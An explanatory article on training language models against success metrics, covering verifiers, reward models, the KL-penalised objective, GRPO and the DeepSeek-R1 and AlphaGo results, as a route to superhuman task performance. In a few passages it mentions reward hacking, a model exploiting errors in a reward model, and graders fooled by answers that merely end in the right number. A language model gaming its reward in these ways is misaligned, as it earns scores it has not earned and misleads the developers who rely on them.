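# Finetuning language models on well-defined success metrics as a route to superhuman task performance

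## What is finetuning on a success metric, and what counts as superhuman?

Finetuning on a success metric trains a language model to do well at a task, whereas ordinary training teaches it to write the way people do. A success metric is any rule that scores outputs, such as whether a checking program accepts a proof, whether a chess move wins the game, or how much an essay shifts its readers' opinions. Developers take a model already trained on a vast quantity of human text, have it produce outputs, score them, and adjust the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Because this process trains the model to score well rather than to match human examples, researchers regard it as a possible route to performance better than people's.

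### From predicting text to raising a score

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) inside its network. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers feed in huge amounts of text and repeatedly adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the right token. The penalty is about 0.7 if p was one half and about 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. The average penalty on unseen text is called the pretraining loss. Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this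 loss measures how well the raw model compresses the information in text. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

A base model asked to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers will probably give some version of Euclid's argument, which is all over the web. The argument multiplies together any finite list of primes and adds one. The result leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list, so its prime factors must be missing from the list. The model will sometimes also repeat a mistake that students make, which is to claim that the product of the first several primes, plus one, is always a new prime. This is false, because 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which is 59 × 509. People write this mistake, so a model that gives it a fair probability is predicting text well.

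A language model produces each token in one forward pass, a single run of the text through the network, and the architecture fixes how much computation each pass uses. A model that must say immediately whether 30,031 is prime has only one pass, which is enough to recall a memorised fact but not to do a long series of trial divisions. If the model first writes out the divisions, trying 17, 19, 23 and so on until 59 works, each written step becomes input to later passes, and the computation adds up across them. Researchers call this intermediate text a chain of thought.

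Finetuning is any further training that changes a base model's weights to suit a task, and its goal need not be to exceed human performance. For example, developers could finetune the model on proofs by professional mathematicians. It would then repeat fewer student errors, but it would still be learning to imitate human text. Reinforcement learning trains the model to achieve high scores instead. The model makes many attempts at a problem, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A proof that wrongly treats 30,031 as prime scores zero, however many people have made the same mistake. In the textbook chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, Lambert summarizes the method as a loop of sampling several answers to each of many questions and moving the weights towards the correct ones, sometimes repeated hundreds or thousands of times over the same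 questions.

Training starts with imitation because a network with random weights would almost never produce a valid proof by chance. Nearly every attempt would score zero, and training would have nothing to reinforce. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from self-play alone, but a chess position offers a few dozen legal moves, while a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at every step. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, give this as the reason reinforcement learning on language models always starts from a pretrained one. To study the whole sequence on a small scale, they pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion weights on human chess games, trained them to imitate sample reasoning, and then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of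 reinforcement learning.

### Where the score comes from

The cleanest scores, called verifiable rewards, come from a verifier, a program that checks an output exactly. If the model writes its proof in a formal language, a proof checker can test every step. Simpler verifiers test less. For code, the verifier runs the model's function on inputs with known results. In Lambert's example, a model has to add up the primes below 20, and a short program extracts the final answer from the response, compares it with 77, and awards one point or none. That program would give full marks to a muddled argument that happened to end in 77, while a proof checker would reject it.

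A second source is a stronger program that labels data. A chess engine can mark the best move in any number of positions, producing synthetic data, which is made by a machine instead of collected from people. Engines make mistakes, but they play far better than any human, so a model can learn things from their labels that it couldn't learn from human games. Shen and colleagues scored their puzzles against a known best line of play, giving the model one point if it found every move and nothing if it missed any. This source requires a stronger program to exist already. Chess has one, but until recently most of mathematics did not.

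For much writing, no program can compute the score, so people have to provide it. Lambert's example is an explanation of opportunity cost, where quality means clarity and helpfulness and there is no right answer to match. Developers gather human judgements of such outputs and train a second model, a reward model, to predict them. They can also use audience-reaction data, which records what people clicked, voted for or bought after reading something, or how their opinions changed. Human reactions are the right metric for persuasion, where the task is to convince readers, but they would be a poor one for Euclid's theorem, because the false claim about 30,031 convinces many readers.

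Developers mix these sources within a single training run. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a run in which fixed rules score reasoning and agent tasks, while another model grades general requests against a written list of criteria.

### No longer a finishing touch

Finetuning used to be a small adjustment at the end of training, as the word suggests, but some developers now devote much more computation to it. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put post-training, which covers everything done to turn a base model into a finished one, at 5,000 of 2.788 million hours of processor time, or under 0.2%. A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* gave a post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. Both figures include imitation as well as reinforcement learning. *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that the coding-tool company Cursor scaled up reinforcement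 learning twentyfold on the same pretrained model, and that post-training used more computation than pretraining had.

*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their computation. Between early 2024 and late 2026, pretraining fell from 67% to 7% of the two companies' combined total, while post-training, including reinforcement learning, rose from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are projections and the exact numbers are uncertain, but the shift toward post-training agrees with what developers report about their own models.

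Producing the attempts accounts for much of the expense. Lambert shows figures from one day of a Microsoft training run with a million attempts. The median attempt took 7 minutes for mathematics and science and 93 minutes for software engineering. The tasks also cost money. In a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on environments, the settings in which a model makes its attempts and receives its scores.

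*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models that had about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127, while the later o3 reached 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The miniature chess experiments by Shen and colleagues suggest why reinforcement learning's share of computation might keep growing. For a model of 20 million weights, the best share rose from 5% to 32% as total computation increased. It is unknown whether those proportions hold for models thousands of times larger.

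### Superhuman compared with whom?

Whether a model counts as superhuman depends on which humans it is compared with. Beating the average adult is a low bar for mathematical proofs, since the average adult cannot prove Euclid's theorem unaided, but it means more for persuasion, which everyone has practiced. Employers care about the comparison with a typical professional, while in chess the usual comparison is with the best living player. The hardest standard is the best team with unlimited time. In mathematics, a model can exceed that standard by proving a long-open conjecture, because it then outdoes everyone who has worked on the problem, including those who spent decades on it.

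People easily confuse these baselines. DeepSeek reports that a variant of its V3.2 model reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. That standard is set by the world's best school pupils, each working alone under a time limit. The result doesn't show how the model compares with a professional number theorist who has a month to spend on the problems.

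Better output is different from faster or cheaper output. In *On the future of language models*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2023) estimates that in mid-2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 could produce as much text as a person types in an hour for about 60 cents. That price could upend whole industries even if no page were better than a competent person's. Cotton-Barratt makes the same point about speed, arguing that a system could transform the world by working fast even if its work on each task stayed at human level.

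A verifier blurs the line between producing answers cheaply and producing better ones, because it can pick a correct answer out of many attempts. If each attempt at a proof succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that is right 1% of the time therefore has about a 95% chance of producing a correct proof within 300 attempts, and a proof checker can identify it with very little computation. Without the checker, someone would have to read 300 proofs, most of them wrong.

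### Cotton-Barratt's thesis and its three test cases

In an essay posted in December 2023, Cotton-Barratt starts from the view that base models get their power from approximating human writing and should therefore level off somewhere near the best human performance. The essay describes two ways past that level. One is scaffolding, which is software that feeds a model prompts, tools and its own earlier outputs, giving it time to reflect. The other is finetuning for tasks with well-defined success metrics. Cotton-Barratt thinks that with enough data, enough training time and a rich enough model space (the set of behaviours that an architecture, size and training method can reach), we might expect models to end up "approximating optimal performance (and hence exceeding human performance) at every task".

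Finetuning on a success metric can produce superhuman performance only where people fall short of the best possible score. A careful ten-year-old can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no amount of training will produce a better player. Similarly, a correct human proof, such as Euclid's, already gets full marks from any checker, so a model can only be superhuman at proving things by proving theorems that people cannot, or by proving a larger share of a hard set than people do.

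A claim about the limit of unlimited data and training is also very hard to refute, and Cotton-Barratt relies little on it. Cotton-Barratt adds that in practice the model space may cap performance on some tasks, and good enough data may be hard to get. Predictions about which tasks should come early and which late can be tested, and Cotton-Barratt offers three cases for making them.

Cotton-Barratt expected models to get good fairly quickly at writing arguments that persuade a given audience, because data on how audiences react is plentiful. This is especially likely if persuasion depends more on the choice of individual sentences than on how a long argument fits together. In chess, programs can generate good synthetic data, so finetuning a model to find winning moves would probably carry it past "top human intuitive play", meaning what the best players see without calculating. The model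 might still lag behind programs that search through future positions, because a single forward pass leaves little room for search. For building a company that makes a lot of money, Cotton-Barratt guessed that developers in the near future would have too little data, and could not train deeply enough, to get superhuman results by finetuning alone.

Persuasion and chess come early, in no particular order, and running a company comes late. The chess prediction includes a human baseline but the persuasion prediction doesn't, so a model could do "pretty well" at persuasion and still lose to a good canvasser. The essay also places software engineering early, because success is so easy to measure, and describes research and executive work as likely to be harder, because feedback from the real world may be slow.

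In June 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt predicted that the language models of 2030 would be superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics, and possibly at protein engineering. Steinhardt expected them to outcompete most professional mathematicians because a computer can check mathematical work automatically. The median forecast on the site Steinhardt consulted was that an AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2028, which turned out to be too late. Steinhardt saw no strong reason for models to level out at or below human ability, and *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) likewise includes the claim that human performance on a task is not an upper bound. Cotton-Barratt agrees that models can become superhuman but disagrees about how. On this view, it is a mistake in principle to extend the trend from GPT-2 through GPT-4 into the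 far superhuman range, because those models were getting better at approximating what people write.

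## Why could training on a metric go past human level when imitation tends not to?

The reason to expect base models to level off near human ability is the way pretraining scores them. The penalty −log p is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match how often people write each continuation. Suppose 30% of the web pages that reach a certain point in Euclid's argument go on to make the students' false claim about primes. A model that gives this claim a probability of 30% gets the lowest possible average penalty at that point, about 0.61. A model that gives it 2% would be better at mathematics, but its average penalty would be about 1.19, so pretraining would push the probability back up.

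If a proof checker scores the same model instead, the average score is the share of attempts that are correct, so the best model never makes the false claim. The people who wrote the training text affect where the model starts, but not which proofs score highest. A persuasion score does depend on people, but on how readers react, not on how well anyone has managed to write.

As Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, imitation also treats all departures from the human text alike, whether the model invents a fact or chooses a different synonym. It pushes the model to reproduce the poor examples in its data along with the good ones.

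A grader doesn't have to be superhuman to reward superhuman work, because checking an answer is often much easier than producing one. Finding a factor of 30,031 by trying primes in order from 2 takes 17 divisions, but checking that 59 × 509 equals 30,031 takes one multiplication. Similarly, a formal proof may take years to find but seconds to check.

Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) use it to explain why training on human preferences works better in practice with a separate reward model. Developers who have collected judgements of which of two outputs is better could train the language model on them directly, but they usually fit a reward model to the judgements first and then train the language model against it. The reward model can't add any information, because it is learned from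 the same judgements. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods lead to equally good models under idealised assumptions, the most important being that the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of preferences.

Researchers tested several explanations by training models to summarise text. They found most support for the idea that a rule for recognising a good summary is simpler than a procedure for writing one, and so easier to learn from the same data. They describe this only as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The case for exact checkers is stronger, because a proof checker's verdict on a new attempt is information that was not in the human data.

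### Imitators that beat the people they imitate

Imitation can still produce a model better than everyone it imitates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with chess in *Transcendence*. They started with about a billion games played on the website Lichess in 2023 and trained models with 50 million weights to predict the written record of each game, one character at a time. The models received no picture of the board, no rules and no player ratings. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and others had cutoffs of 1300 and 1500.

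The 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of around 1500 against the chess engine Stockfish. For the 1000 model, that is a gain of about 500 points, and a player with that advantage wins the great majority of games. The 1500 model did not exceed the ratings in its training data. None of these models played especially well, since even the weakest Stockfish setting in the tests had a rating of about 1550.

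The improvement depended on temperature, a setting that controls how software picks moves from the model's probabilities. At temperature 1 it picks each move as often as the probabilities indicate, while near temperature 0 it almost always picks the most probable move. Zhang and colleagues prove that at temperature 1 a perfect imitator cannot beat the best player in its data if every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. Its average score is then the average of the players' scores, which can't be higher than the best player's score.

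Lowering the temperature turns the model into something like a majority vote. Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and plays each of twelve worse moves 5% of the time. At temperature 1 the model plays the best move 40% of the time, like the players, but near temperature 0 it always does.

In the experiment, the benefit came mostly from a few positions where a blunder would have greatly reduced the chance of winning. Lowering the 1000 model's temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of its chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 points in some. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%.

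Voting only works if people make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that random slips don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. They found less variety in the moves of the higher-rated datasets, which supports this view. They could measure this only in positions that came up more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middle of the game, so the explanation is plausible but not settled.

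Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the same idea on factual knowledge. They made up a world of fictional entities, had simulated experts write paragraphs about it, and finetuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on them. When each expert was right about 20% of the facts and the errors were random, a model trained on paragraphs from 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0.

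People tend to share misconceptions, and a vote then makes the answers worse. If most people who discuss 30,031 call it prime, a low-temperature model will call it prime every time. But Abreu and colleagues describe another way for an imitator to outperform the people it imitates, provided that people write mostly about what they know. Lawyers write most of the text about law and cryptographers write most of the text about cryptography, so a model that imitates both will beat either on an exam that covers both subjects. This doesn't require a low temperature, because it drops the assumption that everyone is equally likely to have written about every subject.

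A model might also combine facts that no one person knows together. If one expert knows which town somebody was born in, and another knows which country the town is in, a model trained on both could name the country of birth when neither expert can. Abreu and colleagues argue that this can happen when learning the separate facts and how to join them is simpler than memorising every combination.

So imitation is limited to the level of a crowd with its knowledge pooled, which can be well above any individual's. This limit is looser than the simple argument suggests, and it explains why a chatbot can discuss more subjects than any professor. But a vote still cannot select a chess move that hardly anyone would consider, however good the move is. Zhang and colleagues say that their result is not evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond a human expert. Training on a metric can go past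 the crowd's level because a checker can give full marks to a proof that nearly everyone would have dismissed.

### Superhuman at prediction

Pretraining does make language models superhuman at one task, predicting text. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people read passages from the web and guess each next token, for a total of about 18,500 guesses. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for OpenAI's GPT-3, and even a model with only 125 million weights beat every participant. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took around five hours, and they ended up close to the average.

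Pretraining teaches a model to spread probability over all the tokens that might come next, not just to guess the most likely one. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with 54 people. Participants saw the token that really came next beside one that a small version of GPT-2 had generated, and estimated how likely each was to be the real one. The researchers used these answers to estimate the average penalty people would get if they could write down probabilities for the entire vocabulary. People again did worse than the small GPT-2.

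The size of the difference is uncertain, partly because participants could choose from only eleven probabilities and some found the scoring hard to understand. Tokens are also an unnatural unit for people, and the gap in the guessing game shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that models may win because they store more general knowledge than people do, and that a good predictor may still be bad at planning.

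This result fits the imitation argument, though it looks like a counterexample. Pretraining scores the model's predictions against the actual text, not against people's guesses about it. So prediction is a task with its own success metric, and people are far from the best possible score. Skill at prediction doesn't carry over to writing because a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to account for every plausible one, including the bad ones.

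A short early essay, *Pushing language models beyond superhuman performance*, argues that models become superhuman at whatever developers directly optimise them for. It says language models weren't superhumanly funny because nobody had trained them to be. The essay also predicted superhuman reasoning in 2023, which was too early.

### How a reward changes the base model's probabilities

Developers rarely train a language model on the score alone. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the best possible model under such training would put all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or share it among several if they tied. Nothing in this training would preserve variety, even if the metric were perfect. Researchers have seen early signs of this collapse in translation, summarisation and code generation, where models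 trained on a score became repetitive and less fluent.

The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model:

expected reward − β × KL(finetuned model, base model)

The expected reward is the average score of the finetuned model's outputs. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the finetuned model's probabilities have moved from the base model's. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the finetuned model to its probability under the base model, taken over outputs sampled from the finetuned model. It is zero if the two models are identical. The number β sets how much reward is needed to offset a given divergence. In practice the starting model has often already had some imitation training, but the mathematics is the same.

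This objective has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives step by step. Write π₀(y) for the base model's probability of producing output y, and r(y) for the score of that output. The best finetuned model gives y the probability

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, rewrite the objective in terms of π*. It becomes a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the finetuned model and π*. That divergence can't be negative, so the objective is highest when it is zero, which means that the finetuned model is π* itself.

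*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula applies equally whether the scores come from human preferences or a verifier. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior belief about what to write and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose correct answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and the base model gives the correct answer 1% of the time. The odds of a correct answer are 1 to 99, and the formula multiplies them by exp(1/β). At β = 0.2 the multiplier is about 148, which raises the probability of the correct answer to about 60%. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 22,000 and the probability becomes 99.6%. If the correct answer instead starts at one in a million, its probability rises to only about 2% at β = 0.1, but to 99.8% at β = 0.05. An answer that starts with zero probability stays at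 zero for any β.

Language models almost never give anything a probability of exactly zero, so a model that starts from human text could end up producing something no human has written. For example, a proof might have fifty steps, each of which the base model would choose half the time given the steps before it. The base model would write the whole proof only about once in 10^15 attempts, and perhaps no person ever has. If this proof is the only output that scores 1, a β just under 0.03 raises its probability to one half.

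The formula also preserves the base model's relative probabilities for outputs with equal scores. If two proofs are correct and the base model is three times as likely to write the first as the second, so is π*. The finetuned model can be much better than people at proving theorems and still write its proofs in a fairly human way.

### Early cases in summarisation and Go

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI showed early on that training on human preferences could produce summaries that people preferred to the human-written examples. They used about 123,000 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by its author, and first trained models to imitate those summaries. Then they paid people to compare pairs of summaries, trained a reward model to predict the choices, and used reinforcement learning to raise the predicted score, with a KL penalty for moving away from the imitation-trained model.

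Evaluators preferred the summaries of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion weights to the human-written ones 61% of the time. A model ten times as large, trained to imitate the human summaries, won only 43% of its comparisons with them. A preference-trained model with 6.7 billion weights did better still. Its summaries tended to be longer than the human ones, which helped it, but it still won about 65% of the time after a correction for length.

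The human-written summaries were a low bar. The Reddit users who wrote them had probably not taken much trouble, so beating them doesn't show that the model could beat a professional editor. Stiennon and colleagues also used thousands of hours of paid work to collect the preferences, and could not afford to put the same effort into high-quality summaries for a model to imitate. Some of the advantage over imitation may therefore have come from better data rather than the change of objective. Training too hard against the reward model also made the summaries worse.

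Go provides a cleaner comparison, though it does not involve language. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network for the program AlphaGo on 30 million positions to predict expert players' moves. It predicted 57% of moves in positions it hadn't seen. They then trained a copy of the network by reinforcement learning in games against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time. The best earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11% against Pachi.

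The copy trained with reinforcement learning played better, but the original imitation-trained network was better at suggesting moves for the finished AlphaGo's search program to examine. AlphaGo's developers presumed that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning had concentrated on the single best one.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, went further and removed the human games, arguing that such data "may impose a ceiling" on performance. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and played against itself. In each position, a search looked ahead to find a better move than the network's first choice. Training taught the network to choose such moves without searching, and the improved network made the next search stronger. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games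 to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted human professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but within a day of starting training AlphaGo Zero was beating it, so in this case matching human play more closely did not mean playing better.

Earlier versions of AlphaGo started from human data and still went past human level. The version that beat Lee Sedol began by imitating people, and AlphaGo Master, which also used human data, won 60 out of 60 online games against top professionals. AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. DeepMind (2017) said the new technique was more powerful because human knowledge no longer constrained it. Leaving out the human games may have helped, but superhuman play did not require it.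 This is encouraging for language models, which have to start from human text.

AlphaGo Zero's superhuman play also depended on combining its network with search. A larger version, trained for 40 days, had a rating of 5,185 when it searched ahead and 3,055 when it played the network's first choice. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Without search, the network was slightly weaker than the 2015 version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion.

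Go also has an advantage that most language tasks lack. Even a game of random moves has a winner, so an untrained network gets a useful signal from its first games. A language model sampling the fifty-step proof would need about 10^15 attempts on average to earn any reward. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar problem with VeriFree, a reward based on the probability the model assigns to a known correct answer. If that probability is almost zero at the start, the model learns nothing.

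The formula for π* describes the best model under the objective, but developers can't compute that model directly. They have to approach it through reinforcement learning, which may never get close. Korbak and colleagues therefore treat defining the target and reaching it as separate problems. Even if the metric is perfect and its optimum is superhuman, training may not find a superhuman model.

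## How is a model trained against a metric, step by step?

Training repeats a short cycle of attempts, scores and weight updates, but much of the work comes before the cycle starts. Developers first have to collect tasks and check that the grader, which is a verifier or reward model, scores attempts at them correctly. The best-documented public example is DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025.

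### From the metric to the first attempts

Suppose developers want a model that is good at number problems, and one of their tasks asks for the smallest prime factor of 30,031. Their metric is the share of final answers that are correct, so the grader has to find the final answer in each response and compare it with the correct one, 59. A grader that reads the last number in the response would mark "59, because 59 × 509 = 30,031" wrong, because it would take 30,031 as the answer. To avoid such errors, developers usually prescribe a format for the final answer, and they should test the grader on responses they know to be right or wrong before training with it.

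The choice of metric also determines which tasks are usable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 26,000 mathematics questions whose answers are numbers, expressions or equations. DeepSeek left out proofs because it is hard to check whether they are correct. The other reasoning tasks were 17,000 programming-competition problems, 8,000 bugs to fix, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, but with four options a random guess earns full marks a quarter of the time.

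Programming problems need test cases, but the competition websites keep theirs private, so DeepSeek made its own for 7,655 problems. One of its older models wrote programs that generated test inputs, including very large ones to catch solutions that were too slow. The developers then ran people's competition submissions against these tests, discarded tests that correct submissions failed, and selected tests that incorrect ones failed. The tests can therefore catch mistakes people make, though a model in training may make new ones.

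With a working grader, developers can measure how often the model already succeeds. They have it attempt each task several times and drop the tasks it always solves or never solves, since it has nothing left to learn from the former and produces no successes to reinforce on the latter. A few attempts give only a rough estimate. A model with a 1% chance of solving a task will fail eight times in a row 92% of the time, so it makes sense to retry discarded tasks once the model has improved.

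At each training step, the model that became DeepSeek-R1-Zero, R1's experimental predecessor, made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. DeepSeek set the temperature to 1 so that the attempts would differ enough to compare.

Finally, developers evaluate the model on tasks it has not seen. To keep test questions out of training, DeepSeek took its mathematics training questions only from competitions held before 2023. It also removed any text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question or solution. This filter eliminated about six million pretraining documents in mathematics alone, but it can't catch paraphrased questions.

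The training reward is a poor substitute for this final test. *MidTool* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach models to use software tools, after first training some of them on extra text about tool use. Both groups finished with similar training rewards, but the models trained on the extra text did clearly better on three outside benchmarks.

### Four ways to use a score

If a stronger program already exists, the simplest method is to train the model to copy its answers, such as a chess engine's labels for positions. When the stronger program is another language model, researchers call this distillation. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1's development to train six smaller models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. Copying takes little compute and is stable because the model gets a target for every token, whereas a grader may give it only one number for thousands of tokens.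 But the copy will rarely be much better than the original, so this method produces superhuman performance only if the stronger program is already superhuman.

*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reviews a newer variant in which the weaker model writes its own attempts and the stronger one supplies better probabilities for each token. This corrects the mistakes the weaker model actually makes.

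If no stronger program is available, developers can train the model on its own successes. In expert iteration, the model makes many attempts, developers keep the best, and the model trains on them as if they were human examples. The improved model then makes new attempts. Lambert lists the self-taught reasoner (STaR), from 2022, among the early examples for language models. A model that perfectly imitated all its correct attempts at a task would never fail that task again, which is the result that π* gives when β is close to zero. In practice, developers have only a handful of correct attempts per task, and they hope that what the model learns from them carries over to other tasks.

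Expert iteration suits slow graders because scoring can happen separately from training. Developers can also inspect the chosen attempts and remove any that are correct but unreadable. It helps to generate new attempts as the model improves. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared training on correct attempts from the starting model with training on correct attempts from the improving model. The two did about equally well early on, but new attempts were clearly better later, when the starting model's work no longer resembled what the trained model would write.

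Expert iteration's main drawback is that it ignores failures. If two of eight attempts find that 59 divides 30,031 and six call the number prime, the model trains on the two and learns nothing directly from the six. Policy-gradient reinforcement learning uses all eight. For each attempt, the training software calculates which small change to the weights would make that attempt more probable. It then multiplies that change by the attempt's advantage, which is positive if the attempt did better than expected and negative if it did worse. This method is attractive when grading is fast and reliable and the model succeeds some of the time.

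If only people can judge the output, the grader is a reward model. Training usually fits its scores r to people's choices between pairs of responses, so that

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A response that scores one point higher than another should therefore win about 73% of comparisons. Developers collect the judgements once and can then score millions of new attempts, but the language model can exploit any error in the reward model. DeepSeek used another model, DeepSeek-V3, in place of human judges for R1. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and the developers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. They used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

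### Group relative policy optimisation

A policy-gradient method has to estimate the score the model is likely to get on a problem, because success on a hard problem is more informative than success on an easy one. The older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to predict the final score from a partly written attempt. This network is often about as large as the language model. The final score is also hard to predict, because the model may correct a mistake later in a long chain of thought.

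*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the second network. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the average score of the group serves as the expectation. If the scores are r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.

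Suppose two of the eight attempts at factoring 30,031 are correct and score 1, while the others score 0. The mean score is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the two correct attempts more probable and the six wrong ones less probable, and it gives each correct attempt more weight than each wrong one.

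| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success or a rare failure therefore gets an advantage far from zero. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every score equals the mean and the formula divides zero by zero. Software avoids this by adding a tiny constant to the standard deviation, as *AgentMath* (2025) does, so that every advantage is zero. This means that when all eight attempts fail, they don't become less likely.

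If the model solves a task with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts is useful, meaning that it contains both successes and failures, is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. For a group of eight, the chance is 90% at p = 25% but only 8% at p = 1%. With 64 attempts, the number *DeepSeekMath* used, the chance at p = 1% rises to 47%. If the model solves a task once in a million attempts, no practical group size will help much.

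The full GRPO objective adds two restraints to the advantages. For each token, training tries to increase

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL

averaged over the tokens in each attempt and then over the attempts in the group. Every token in an attempt has the same advantage A. A correct solution that includes a pointless detour therefore reinforces the detour too, and only comparison over many attempts can separate useful steps from useless ones.

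The ratio ρ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that wrote the attempt. These versions differ because producing attempts takes a lot of compute, so developers make several updates from each batch. In training R1-Zero, DeepSeek made 16 updates from each batch of 8,192 attempts. The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε or above 1 + ε with the nearer limit.

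Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token in a correct attempt had a probability of 10%. Raising that probability with the same batch improves the objective only up to 12%. If a token in a wrong attempt also started at 10%, lowering its probability would help only down to 8%. These limits keep a single batch of attempts from changing the model too much.

The KL term penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference model, as a similar term does in the standard objective. GRPO estimates it for each token as q − log q − 1, where q is the reference model's probability for that token divided by the current model's. If the reference model gives the token a probability of 10% and the current model gives it 20%, q is 0.5 and the estimate is about 0.19. If the two probabilities are equal, the estimate is zero.

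*DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, but DeepSeek used only 0.001 for R1-Zero and replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps. In the formula for π*, a β of 0.001 would multiply the odds of a correct answer by exp(1000), so in principle the penalty barely limited what training could reach. In practice, the limit was whether the model ever produced a correct attempt. DeepSeek also set ε to 10 in the first reinforcement-learning stage for R1, which let a token's probability rise to eleven times its previous value before clipping. Lower values had prevented the model from learning from many tokens, while higher ones risked instability.

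GRPO's main advantage over PPO is convenience. When DeepSeek compared them on mathematics with a 16-billion-weight model, PPO at its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO but nearly matched it after careful tuning.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

OpenAI's o1 already used large-scale reinforcement learning when DeepSeek released R1, but DeepSeek published its method. In September 2025, *Nature* published a version of the report, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The experiment that attracted the most attention, R1-Zero, applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first training it to imitate human-written solutions. The developers suspected that human examples would restrict the ways of reasoning the model could discover.

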